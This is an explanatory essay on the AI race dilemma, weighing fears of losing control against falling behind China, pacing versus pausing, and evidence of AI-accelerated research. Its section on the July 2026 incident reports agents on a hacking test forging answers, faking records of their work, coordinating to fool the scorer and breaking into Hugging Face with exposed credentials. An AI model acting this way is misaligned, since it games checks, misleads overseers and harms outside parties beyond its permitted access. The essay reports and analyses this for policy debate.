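# The AI race dilemma: fear of losing control and fear of falling behind China

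## The two fears and the words needed to discuss them

The AI race dilemma confronts the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence and the governments that oversee them. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes the choice as "slow down and risk falling behind, or press ahead and risk losing control." A developer that hurries may build a system that nobody can control, but if it slows down, a rival may overtake it and then cause the disaster anyway or misuse its lead.

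Senior people voiced both fears in the same week of September 2026. Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, wrote that no company had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend) or monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause because "the Chinese won't pause". He added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters".

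The fear of falling behind combines two worries that support different conclusions. One is that the rival is careless. In Time in 2023, Katja Grace, a researcher who surveys AI scientists about the future of their field, described the worry that if a safer lab pauses, everyone's future might depend on a more reckless one. This gives a lab a reason to hurry only if it really is safer than its rivals and stays safer while hurrying.

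The other worry is that the rival is competent, keeps control of what it builds and uses the power badly. People raise it most often about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most mental tasks at least as well as the most capable people. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both hold that a more democratic world depends on democracies building AGI before authoritarian states do. Here the rival's politics matter more than its safety record. But this argument depends on somebody being able to control the winning system, because if nobody can, it makes little difference who built it.

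*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds war as a third danger, alongside being overtaken and losing control, because a country that expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage may be tempted to strike first.

### Who is racing whom

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability yet reached. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the top four in the United States. Meta also competes with them. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, their chief executives have also spoken of pursuing AGI, but their budgets are far smaller. Zhipu had raised about $2 billion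 in total, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI.

The Trump administration's July 2025 action plan has "Winning the Race" in its title. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* observes that this treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one winner. Beijing's main blueprint, the AI+ Initiative, is about spreading AI through industry. Transformer found no reference in it to AGI or to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability).

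The historian Niall Ferguson distinguishes two AI races in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026). One is between around five companies ("perhaps just two", at most a dozen), and the other is between two superpowers. The companies compete for customers, investors and prestige, and as Grace pointed out in Time, most people have little reason to care whether Meta beats Microsoft. But the governments are competing for military and economic power, so coming second could matter to everyone in the losing country.

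When leaving Anthropic in September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon condemned the race between OpenAI and Anthropic, which would continue even if every Chinese developer shut down.

People often treat the two races as one, but a remedy for one may not affect the other. A federal law limiting how fast every American developer could move would greatly slow the contest that Coxon described, but it would not bind DeepSeek or Alibaba, which have their headquarters in Hangzhou. Controls on exporting advanced chips slow Chinese developers but leave OpenAI and Anthropic as free to race each other as before. An agreement between Washington and Beijing could slow both races, but only if each government then imposed the limits on its own companies.

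The confusion also has political uses. In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have made companies test powerful models for safety before releasing them. Transformer reports that a campaign website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The website was using the race between countries to argue against a remedy for the race between companies. Ferguson thinks a détente between the superpowers could ease the company race too, because the leading American companies would have less need to behave ruthlessly.

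Some people doubt that the national race exists, at least as Washington describes it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a US-China race for dominance largely a fiction and says the real race to AGI is among mostly American companies. Rendall and colleagues likewise see no sign yet that China is determined to race to superintelligence. These sources are not fully independent, since Transformer's article draws on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, and Rendall and colleagues cite the same paper. Even if they are right, China might not agree to slow down. A country can choose not to race to superintelligence and still want its AI industry to grow as fast as possible, and Hajdari (2026), reporting for Euronews in July, found no sign that Beijing wished to go slower.

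### A race that no runner wants, and some terms

Grace compares the AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. Everyone can reach them by stepping carefully. Then one person reasons that although a sprint might break the ice and drown them all, Bob may be about to sprint anyway, so it would be better to have somebody more careful in front. Nobody wants a sprint, but one may start because each person is watching the others. In an ordinary arms race somebody can win, whereas here the ice breaks under the fastest runner too.

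Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, also distinguishes racing from being in a situation that rewards racing, since many groups may race without being in one. Grace pictures rival cities hauling wooden horses through their gates, each afraid that the others will get the treasure first, though nobody yet knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The neighbours' hauling is a poor reason for a city to want the biggest horse.

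To say anything more exact about the AI case takes a small vocabulary.

*Compute* means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train and run AI models. Over the past decade, more compute and more data have steadily improved performance, which is why so much of the competition is over chips.

A *lead* is how far one developer or country is ahead, measured in time or in compute. If an American company finished a model in January and a Chinese company matched it in July, the American lead would be six months. If American companies had ten times as much compute as Chinese companies, their lead in compute would be ten to one. It is hard to convert one figure into the other, because a developer with fewer chips can use them more efficiently or train its model on the outputs of a stronger one (called distillation). A lead in months also depends on which models are compared.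 In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had an unreleased model more powerful than the one it had just released, so a comparison of public products could have understated its position.

*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against their developers' intentions in ways that people can no longer stop or reverse. Rendall and colleagues stress that a system could do great harm without malice, as a by-product of pursuing some other goal, for instance by using up resources that people need. They also don't think switching it off would be an easy solution, because almost any goal gives a system a reason to avoid being switched off, and a sufficiently capable one could copy itself elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, but that Hugging Face detected and contained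 the intrusion. Because people could still stop it, the incident was a warning of loss of control in the sense used here, not a case of it.

*Pacing* means deliberately developing more capable models below the maximum speed, without stopping. A *pause* is a complete stop to training more capable models for some period. Amodei (2026) stresses the difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Under pacing, training continues, but companies take adequate time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. Connor Martin, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, attributes the preference for pacing to a kind of fatalism in the industry. If somebody will eventually invent the technology anyway, an indefinite pause looks impractical, but slowing development somewhat might still give people time to put safeguards in place.

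The remaining terms describe who slows down. *Unilateral restraint* means one developer or country slows down whatever its rivals do. A *common rule* limits the pace of every competitor at once. Companies prefer the common rule. The experts Fortune consulted said that no company can credibly slow down alone, because it would lose ground to less cautious rivals. They said the labs want neutral, government-backed guidance that holds everyone to the same rules at the same time. Martin similarly thinks that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic will slow down without some assurance that the other won't take advantage.

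Whether a limit is a common rule or unilateral restraint depends on whether the race in question is between companies or between countries. For Anthropic, a limit on all American developers is a common rule because it also binds OpenAI, but for a Washington official worried about China, it is unilateral restraint by the United States. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that both companies and policymakers fear that slowing alone would cede the frontier to China. Much of the argument about whether slowing down is naive comes from people thinking of different races. The existence of two races may also explain why an expert told CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) that getting both companies and countries to slow could be harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War.

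### From a model to a change of tone

The image of AI developers racing towards a cliff edge goes back at least to 2013, when Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute released *Racing to the Precipice*, a technical report by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. *Racing to the Precipice* presents a simple model in which teams can get ahead by skimping on safety. It is usually dated to 2016, when the journal AI and Society published it. Who first used the image is unclear, and its meaning has never been settled. In 2017 China's State Council set out a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The consultancy Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS responded in a sponsored article, quoted by Transformer, that the United States stood "at the precipice of another defining moment in history". The danger they meant was losing to China. By 2026 analysts were warning in CBS News' *U.S. and China must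 get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries might together drive all of humanity "off a cliff".

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), a March open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, was the first widely signed call to stop, eventually drawing more than 31,000 signatures. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter already called for a common rule, saying that the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors" and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange a pause quickly. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that it was not seeking a ban on AI research in general or on products already in use.

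No leading developer stopped. Amodei still thinks the idea "made little sense" at the time, because the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a fair point about alignment research, but it is less convincing against the rest of the letter. The signatories also wanted time to write shared safety protocols and build up regulators, and neither task had to wait for better models.

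The mood inside leading AI companies shifted in the summer of 2026. In late July, more than 1,100 of their employees signed a new open letter, and Deseret News (2026) counted 1,376 names by mid-August, at least a quarter of them anonymous. The signatories wrote that society "may need the option to buy time". They were asking for the ability to slow AI development, not yet for a slowdown, though the newspaper described the letter as a plea to slow down.

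Their employers went further. On September 12 Amodei published an essay arguing that AI companies must slow how fast they improve their models, and setting out a three-step plan. Musk replied within hours that "Dario is right". Altman said that OpenAI would take similar steps, and Google's leaders agreed too within a day.

The reception outside the industry was cooler. When asked whether AI companies should slow down, President Trump said the United States was leading China and should stay ahead (Chen, 2026, *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*). Amodei had also asked Washington to stop selling powerful AI chips to China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported the Chinese commerce ministry's objections two days later. Reporters for the state-run newspaper Global Times, in *How US AI executives'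 calls for a safety slowdown* (2026), accused the American companies of wanting to protect their market dominance and pointed out that they were still adding computing power and preparing to sell shares.

The evidence on the executives' motives is mixed. AI stocks fell after the announcements, and Altman said safety concerns would delay OpenAI's share offering, neither of which suggests a simple commercial ploy. But a common rule would hurt the leading companies much less than slowing down alone, and Amodei presents it as a way to gain time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States’ lead in AI". The executives may well be sincere about the danger and also be asking for the remedy that suits them best.

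Chinese companies have not joined the call. But on December 1, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke argued in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that it has become harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a side issue.

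## Why moving faster is thought to raise the risk of losing control

A very capable AI system might be dangerous however long its makers took to build it. The case for slowing down also depends on the claim that the same system is more dangerous if they build it in one year rather than three.

One reason is that each round of testing is getting slower while new models arrive sooner. Developers find a model's faults mainly by running it and watching what it does, which takes longer as models take on longer jobs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an essay of June 2026, reports that the length of the software tasks models can reliably finish alone has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months before. In March 2024 the company's Claude Opus 3 managed tasks that take a person four minutes, and two years later Claude Opus 4.6 managed tasks that take twelve hours.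 METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found that the later Claude Mythos Preview was already near the limit of what its existing tasks could measure, so testers will need harder tasks to establish what the next model can do.

Faster development also means that researchers know less about one model when the next arrives. Suppose they need nine months to find a model's most serious flaw, trace it to its cause in training and confirm a fix. The fix is ready in time if a new generation comes every year, but if one comes every six months, the next model is trained with the same flaw and the fix is for a model that is already out of date.

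AI can speed up safety research, but it may well speed up work on making models more capable even more. AI systems do best at research where they can work to raise a score. Such a score is usually available for making a model more capable, but usually not for finding out whether it is hiding something. In April 2026 Anthropic published an experiment in which Claude agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on the problem and closed roughly 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, costing about $18,000. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

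As AI systems write more of the code and run more of the experiments in AI research, fewer people see how a new model came to be the way it is. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people cannot read code as fast as Claude writes it. A company in a hurry must then either wait for its reviewers or let AI review the code. Anthropic already has Claude read every proposed change. When Anthropic ran this reviewer on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's chatbot website, which improves on human review alone but would still have let the other two thirds through.

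A flaw in a model that is helping to train its successor could be passed on, which could make it harder to fix afterwards than a bug in a website. Anthropic fears that misalignment, now rare, could keep growing "more frequent but less understood", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self-improvement could end in lost human control*.

### When progress feeds on itself

*Recursive self-improvement* means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. A better model speeds up the research, and the faster research produces a still better model sooner. A company that doubles its chips and hires a thousand engineers will progress quickly, but the process is not recursive if its better models do not speed up the next round of research. Giving engineers an AI coding tool that never improves is not recursive either, because it makes them faster only once.

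Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the loop into steps. A more capable model supplies more research labour, which increases the total research effort, which in turn yields a more capable model. Research effort also depends on having chips for experiments. The loop can weaken at any of these steps, and for Davidson the key question is whether progress would keep accelerating if the amount of compute stayed fixed. If it would not, the pace of progress depends on the supply of chips.

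Companies use the term for different stages of this process. Anthropic's essay reserves it for a system that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and says "we are not there yet". Amodei uses it for the feedback already under way, which he says is starting to happen across the industry. *RSI Is the New AGI* quotes OpenAI on "early signs" of it, and reports that many observers think today's coding agents are far from that goal because human engineers still organise and judge their work. These accounts disagree less than they seem to, because the feedback can start long before people stop being involved.

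Anthropic has published a good deal of evidence that it has started. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In one of the company's standard tests, a model has to make a small AI training program run faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach a fourfold speed-up. Claude Opus 4 averaged threefold in May 2025, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview reached 52-fold.

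Choosing what to work on is harder to automate. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude models what they would have done next. In April the best model's suggestion beat the researcher's choice 64% of the time, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. Since Anthropic picked only moments when the researcher had made a mistake, and another Claude model judged the answers, the results show that Claude is improving but not that its judgement is better than a researcher's.

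### How much faster Anthropic is moving

All these figures come from a company with an interest in appearing ahead. On November 5, METR published an outside check based on eleven weeks inside Anthropic. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, the figure is 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

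The estimate is rough, and METR would not be surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3 or 3. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Readers also cannot check most of what the evaluators found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the ground that it could speed up other developers, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimate is more credible because the evaluators were not looking for this result. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt of the safety group Redwood Research had predicted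 a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than two times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why with a simple model. Better algorithms are only one source of more capable models, alongside more training compute, so for capabilities to improve twice as fast, algorithms must improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments, and in the model the speed of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour multiplied by the square root of experiment compute. With compute unchanged, doubling the speed takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. After allowing for the easy ideas being found first, Cotra, who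 works at METR but had no part in the assessment, estimates that AI speeds up researchers by about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects to the assumption that compute stayed unchanged. A company whose researchers had become so productive would have a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. In this kind of model, doubling both labour and experiment compute is enough to double the speed of discovery, whereas labour would have to rise fourfold if compute stayed fixed. Tadepalli concludes that AI explains less than half of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in *training* compute could not explain it, but that does not rule out growth in compute for experiments.

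Whether chips or Claude caused the speedup hardly matters for testing and safety research, which have equally little time either way, but it matters a great deal for what happens next. If AI is causing most of the speedup, the acceleration may compound, and Cotra's self-described naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. If experiment compute is causing much of it, the feedback loop is weaker, and a limit on research compute would slow it down. Davidson takes a middle position, arguing that the doubling rules out the strongest claims that a compute shortage would keep the loop from starting, but that a shortage could still constrain it later.

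Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this kind of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier pace. Automated research must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the change, and further acceleration must look likely. On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on anything it had observed in current ones. It has not published the forecasts behind the decision, so outsiders can't judge how good they are.

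The changes to Anthropic's filings are at least as informative as the announcement. On October 26 the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. Its August risk report had put the acceleration at less than double, but METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed that threshold by mid-July. Zinner reports that the private version of the report implied a factor of 1.97, and that most of the researchers involved, at METR and at Anthropic, lean towards thinking the company had not yet crossed it. It is a problem that so much expert effort could not settle the question. Benchmark scores describe research that is already finished, so a rule that requires a developer to take more care once it is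 moving fast will tend to take effect late. The faster the developer is moving, the more progress it will tend to have made by then.

### What happened at Hugging Face

Amodei's two stated reasons for wanting to slow down are this acceleration and the OpenAI incident of July 2026. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing the incident, and METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the fullest outside account.

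OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent receives a piece of software with a known weakness and must use it to break in and retrieve a "flag", a string of data that proves it succeeded. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the rest. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an oversight by the test's designers.

Agents stuck on impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat. They found that they could leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages, and about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. Within hours they had worked out how the test generated its flags, which would have let them produce any answer they needed. But their written reasoning shows that they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and disqualify any agent that had obtained a flag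 the wrong way. OpenAI had not switched on any such check, so the agents could have submitted their forged flags and passed.

Instead, the agents looked for a general way to fool the scorer. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Others risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would give the group information, sometimes after "recruiter" agents had pressed them to. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts METR examined contained faked records of what an agent had done, though METR found only small trials of the technique.

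The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this project. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The agents hoped to look at other people's ExploitGym runs to learn how the scorer worked. The next day they got their own code running on the company's servers and began moving through its systems, and about 700 agents joined in. Many acknowledged in their reasoning that this was outside their task, but went ahead because it might help the others. Most of the activity died down on July 12, when many of the agents' runs ended for reasons METR could not determine. Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13.

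The agents also broke into a computing environment that another company's customer was renting, and gained administrator access to OpenAI's package store. METR did not assess the full extent of the security damage. Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. By July 13, the agents still had no general way to bypass the scorer.

Although the incident did little harm, Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with the same disposition could have caused a catastrophe. He worries that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers), potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This forecast assumes that agents will become more capable faster than they become better behaved. OpenAI and its rivals now have strong reasons to fix the problem, but Axios' *AI's agent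 containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't think better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents. A lasting fix therefore probably means changing how the models behave. Slower progress would allow more time to do that before a more dangerous swarm appears, since at half the speed Amodei's six to twelve months would become twelve to twenty-four.

The incident is weaker evidence that haste was the cause, because a slow and patient developer could also have given its agents a shared package store. But two details do bear on speed. First, OpenAI has said that agents were already using unauthorised message boards during training in May, two months before the attack. METR did not study those earlier cases, so its findings cannot show whether a less hurried company would have stopped them. Second, it took a lot of work to understand about one week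 of agents' behaviour. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents they describe as often unreliable, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits, and they returned to OpenAI twice to fill gaps in the data. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) calls the incident a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### What a gained year would be good for

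Amodei argues that current models, unlike the weak ones of 2023, are "an almost endless gold mine" of insight. He believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

METR's investigation is a fair test of this because it left large questions open. It did not cover whether the July behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour and what might remove it. A year would be long enough to make real progress on all of these. Researchers could rerun the scenario with changes, search the training records for when the behaviour appeared, then retrain a model and see whether it came back. None of this was possible in 2023, when no model could have organised such an attack, so Amodei is right on this point.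 But time alone would not be enough. METR could not run the main model behind the attack, and OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't either.

Some uses of the year don't depend on solving alignment. In the first weeks of an Anthropic security project, Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities, and the difficulty now is patching them fast enough. A year of patching would leave fewer vulnerabilities for any hostile or runaway system to exploit. Scientific American reported that when Anthropic said in June that the world should have the option to slow down or temporarily pause, it wanted to give both alignment research and "societal structures" time to catch up.

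Amodei's comparison with 2023 could also support saving the slowdown for later, since the models of 2026 may look just as uninformative by 2028, and time may be worth more the closer models come to being dangerous. But developers would have to recognise the right moment, and Anthropic's admission that it has noticed acceleration only in hindsight suggests that they might miss it. Waiting would also leave more of the safety research to AI systems whose trustworthiness is in doubt.

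If newer models behave better than older ones, slowing down leaves people using the flawed ones for longer, even if every developer slows down. How much this matters depends on which models are dangerous. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, while the disaster Amodei describes would come from more capable successors. On that view, using today's models for a few more months is a minor drawback, particularly as developers can keep fixing them in the meantime.

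Delay also postpones the benefits of AI, and some people would not live to receive them. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he writes that his own father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. If he is right about the cures, a year's delay could lead to a great many preventable deaths. The loss would probably be less than a full year of progress, because pacing would hold back new models without taking away existing ones, and Anthropic expects today's capabilities to bring major changes even if they never improve. Still, anyone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is tiny, or doubts that another year of research would reduce it, has a good reason to prefer speed. This comparison also assumes that a delay would gain a year, which it would not if a less careful rival used the time to catch up.

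## The argument that China would not stop

The usual reason for thinking that a slowdown would waste time rather than gain it is that China would not take part. People often treat this as a complete argument, but it takes four premises to conclude that American developers should not slow down:

1. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would continue.
2. The Chinese developers would then overtake them.
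3. A Chinese lead would be worse than the extra risk of catastrophe that comes from racing.
4. The United States and China cannot make an enforceable agreement to slow down together.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. If Chinese developers would slow down too, the United States loses nothing by going first. If they would continue but could not catch up, American developers can slow down for a while and still be ahead. If a Chinese lead is the lesser evil, it may be worth risking. And if an enforceable agreement is available, neither country has to slow down alone. For example, someone who is 80% sure of each premise and treats them as independent should be only about 41% sure of all four. The real figure would be somewhat higher, because if China were determined to continue, it would also be more likely to overtake the United States and less likely to sign an agreement.

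The argument is strongest against unilateral restraint. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* says that most people who discuss a pause want a mutual one. Even Pause AI, the campaign group it calls the most extreme of them, mainly asks for an international treaty that includes China. Only the fourth premise counts against such a treaty, and it depends on whether each country could check what the other was doing. The second premise depends on the size of the American lead. The first and third are beliefs about what China wants and what it would do with power.

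### How Amodei has made the case

Amodei has made this argument repeatedly since 2024, although he now wants to slow down. In an essay that year, he proposed an "entente strategy". As Transformer describes it, allied countries would build AI quickly while keeping the most important chips from their rivals. Authoritarian countries could then become liberal democracies and share in the economic benefits, or face a military with superior AI.

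He returned to the subject in January 2025, after DeepSeek had come close to American models in some respects at a lower cost. *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and export controls* quotes him as arguing that companies in democracies "must have better models than those in China if we want to prevail". He expected that AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would need millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. In his view, if China could not get the chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a time. NBC DFW reported that he did not regard DeepSeek itself as an adversary but was concerned about what the Chinese Communist Party would do with the technology.

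In an interview with ChinaTalk early that year, he agreed with the objection that China would "just jump ahead" if America passed laws restricting AI, calling it "absolutely correct". Given AI's economic and military value, he thought it rational for both countries to keep going "absent very strong evidence of danger".

His fullest statement came in January 2026, in an essay on what he called the adolescence of technology. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that if one company declined to build it, others would build it nearly as fast. Even if all companies in democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would continue, because the potential gains are enormous and nobody can enforce a ban. He therefore thought it untenable to stop AI or even to slow it substantially.

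The same essay explains why he thinks it matters so much who builds powerful AI first. Dictators have always needed people to carry out their orders, and soldiers and police refuse to do some things. A government with powerful AI would need far fewer people. It could use swarms of autonomous drones to put down dissent, read all its citizens' communications to find out who disagreed with it, and tailor propaganda to each person over years. If other countries had nothing comparable, it could dominate them too, which might result in a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship. Amodei puts China at the top of his list of worries because it combines strong AI with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. The list also includes democracies and AI companies.

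This argument is better than the usual talk of winning and losing because it gives a reason why a lead might be impossible to reverse. Many dictatorships have fallen when their own forces stopped obeying them. If AI removes that weakness, a regime that would otherwise have lasted decades might last indefinitely.

By September Amodei was saying that companies must slow down, but his view of China had hardly changed. In a passage quoted in Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), he agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He argued that projects associated with the Communist Party would run the alignment risks that American companies were "carefully preventing" or, if they avoided those risks, could dominate democracies militarily, for instance with AI-driven drones. American companies could therefore slow down only by as much as they were ahead. To lengthen that lead,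 he wanted Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment and, as Stan reported, to crack down on smuggling and on China's remote use of data centres abroad. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) reports his prediction that these measures, done well, would widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years.

Amodei's view of the danger had changed. In 2025 he had made an exception for very strong evidence, and by September 2026 he thought that faster progress and the Hugging Face incident had provided it. He had also become more open to a deal. In January he was sceptical of almost all international cooperation on AI, with a possible exception for biological weapons, but the third step of the September plan is coordination with authoritarian governments. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still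 calls a pause infeasible and undesirable because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he wants the United States to pursue coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls.

So Amodei has gone from treating China as a reason not to slow down much to treating it as a limit on how much to slow down. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the January essay already proposed using chip controls to gain a few years in which democracies could build AI more carefully. Leavy (2026) accepts Amodei's premises but sides with Trump in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If American companies slowed down by no more than their lead, China would narrow the gap but not take first place. To stay within that limit, the companies would have to know how long their lead was.

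### Would Chinese developers continue?

Chinese companies probably wouldn't stop work just because American ones had. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates parts of a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who writes kernels, the low-level code that makes AI run efficiently on chips. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year. He writes that he has "no choice but to join the cruel arms race, too," because if he slacked off or sabotaged the training of new models, other companies' models would still improve and end his career anyway.

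Liu is one engineer, and this reason for continuing is that everybody else is continuing, so we can't infer from it what he would do if they slowed down. But he also says he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make the most advanced AI cheaply available to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control it. He would still have that reason to continue if both companies halved their pace.

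It is harder to say what Chinese developers would continue doing. Kyle Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in written testimony that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for AGI, which fits the AI+ Initiative's focus on industry. China's security agencies want AI for offence and defence. Transformer reports that China's latest Five-Year Plan, published in March, promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing has also made no concerted effort to pool the country's computing power, which a state-led attempt at AGI would require. Some prominent Chinese scientists doubt that larger language models will lead to AGI and think AGI will need a robot body.

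If this is right, China could keep working on AI for years without getting close to the systems Amodei fears. But the evidence is about China's plans while America leads. If American companies slowed down, Beijing might see a chance it does not see now. Applied AI also overlaps with general AI, since a better general model makes a better factory assistant. The first premise is therefore close to certain if it means that Chinese developers would keep improving their models, but much less certain if it means that they would race to superintelligence with nobody ahead of them.

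Which meaning matters depends on how much American companies slow down. If they stopped for several years, ordinary Chinese progress would be enough to overtake them. If they lost only a few months, Chinese developers would probably have to speed up to take the lead, and there is little evidence that they would speed up.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, proposes testing whether China would agree to slow down. The United States would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. American companies would start again only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing. The attempt would shrink the American lead,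 and China might negotiate slowly on purpose, but it would provide some evidence of China's intentions.

### The German bomb and the missile gap

Americans have been sure before that a dangerous rival was racing them. In 1939 physicists had good reason to fear a German atomic bomb. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann had split the uranium nucleus in Berlin in December 1938. The following August, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. That fear helped launch the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

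But there was hardly a race, because in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would not come in time to affect the war. Germany settled for a modest research programme that never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1944 an American intelligence mission captured papers in Strasbourg that showed Germany was nowhere near a bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project soon afterwards, but almost all his colleagues stayed. They tested their first bomb in July 1945, two months after Germany surrendered.

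The scientists of 1939 were reasonable to worry about a Nazi bomb, since it would have been a disaster and they could not see into German laboratories. They were right about the physics but overestimated Germany's effort. The case also shows that a project can continue after the rival that justified it is gone, and that it can create a new rival. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned a small Soviet programme into a crash programme.

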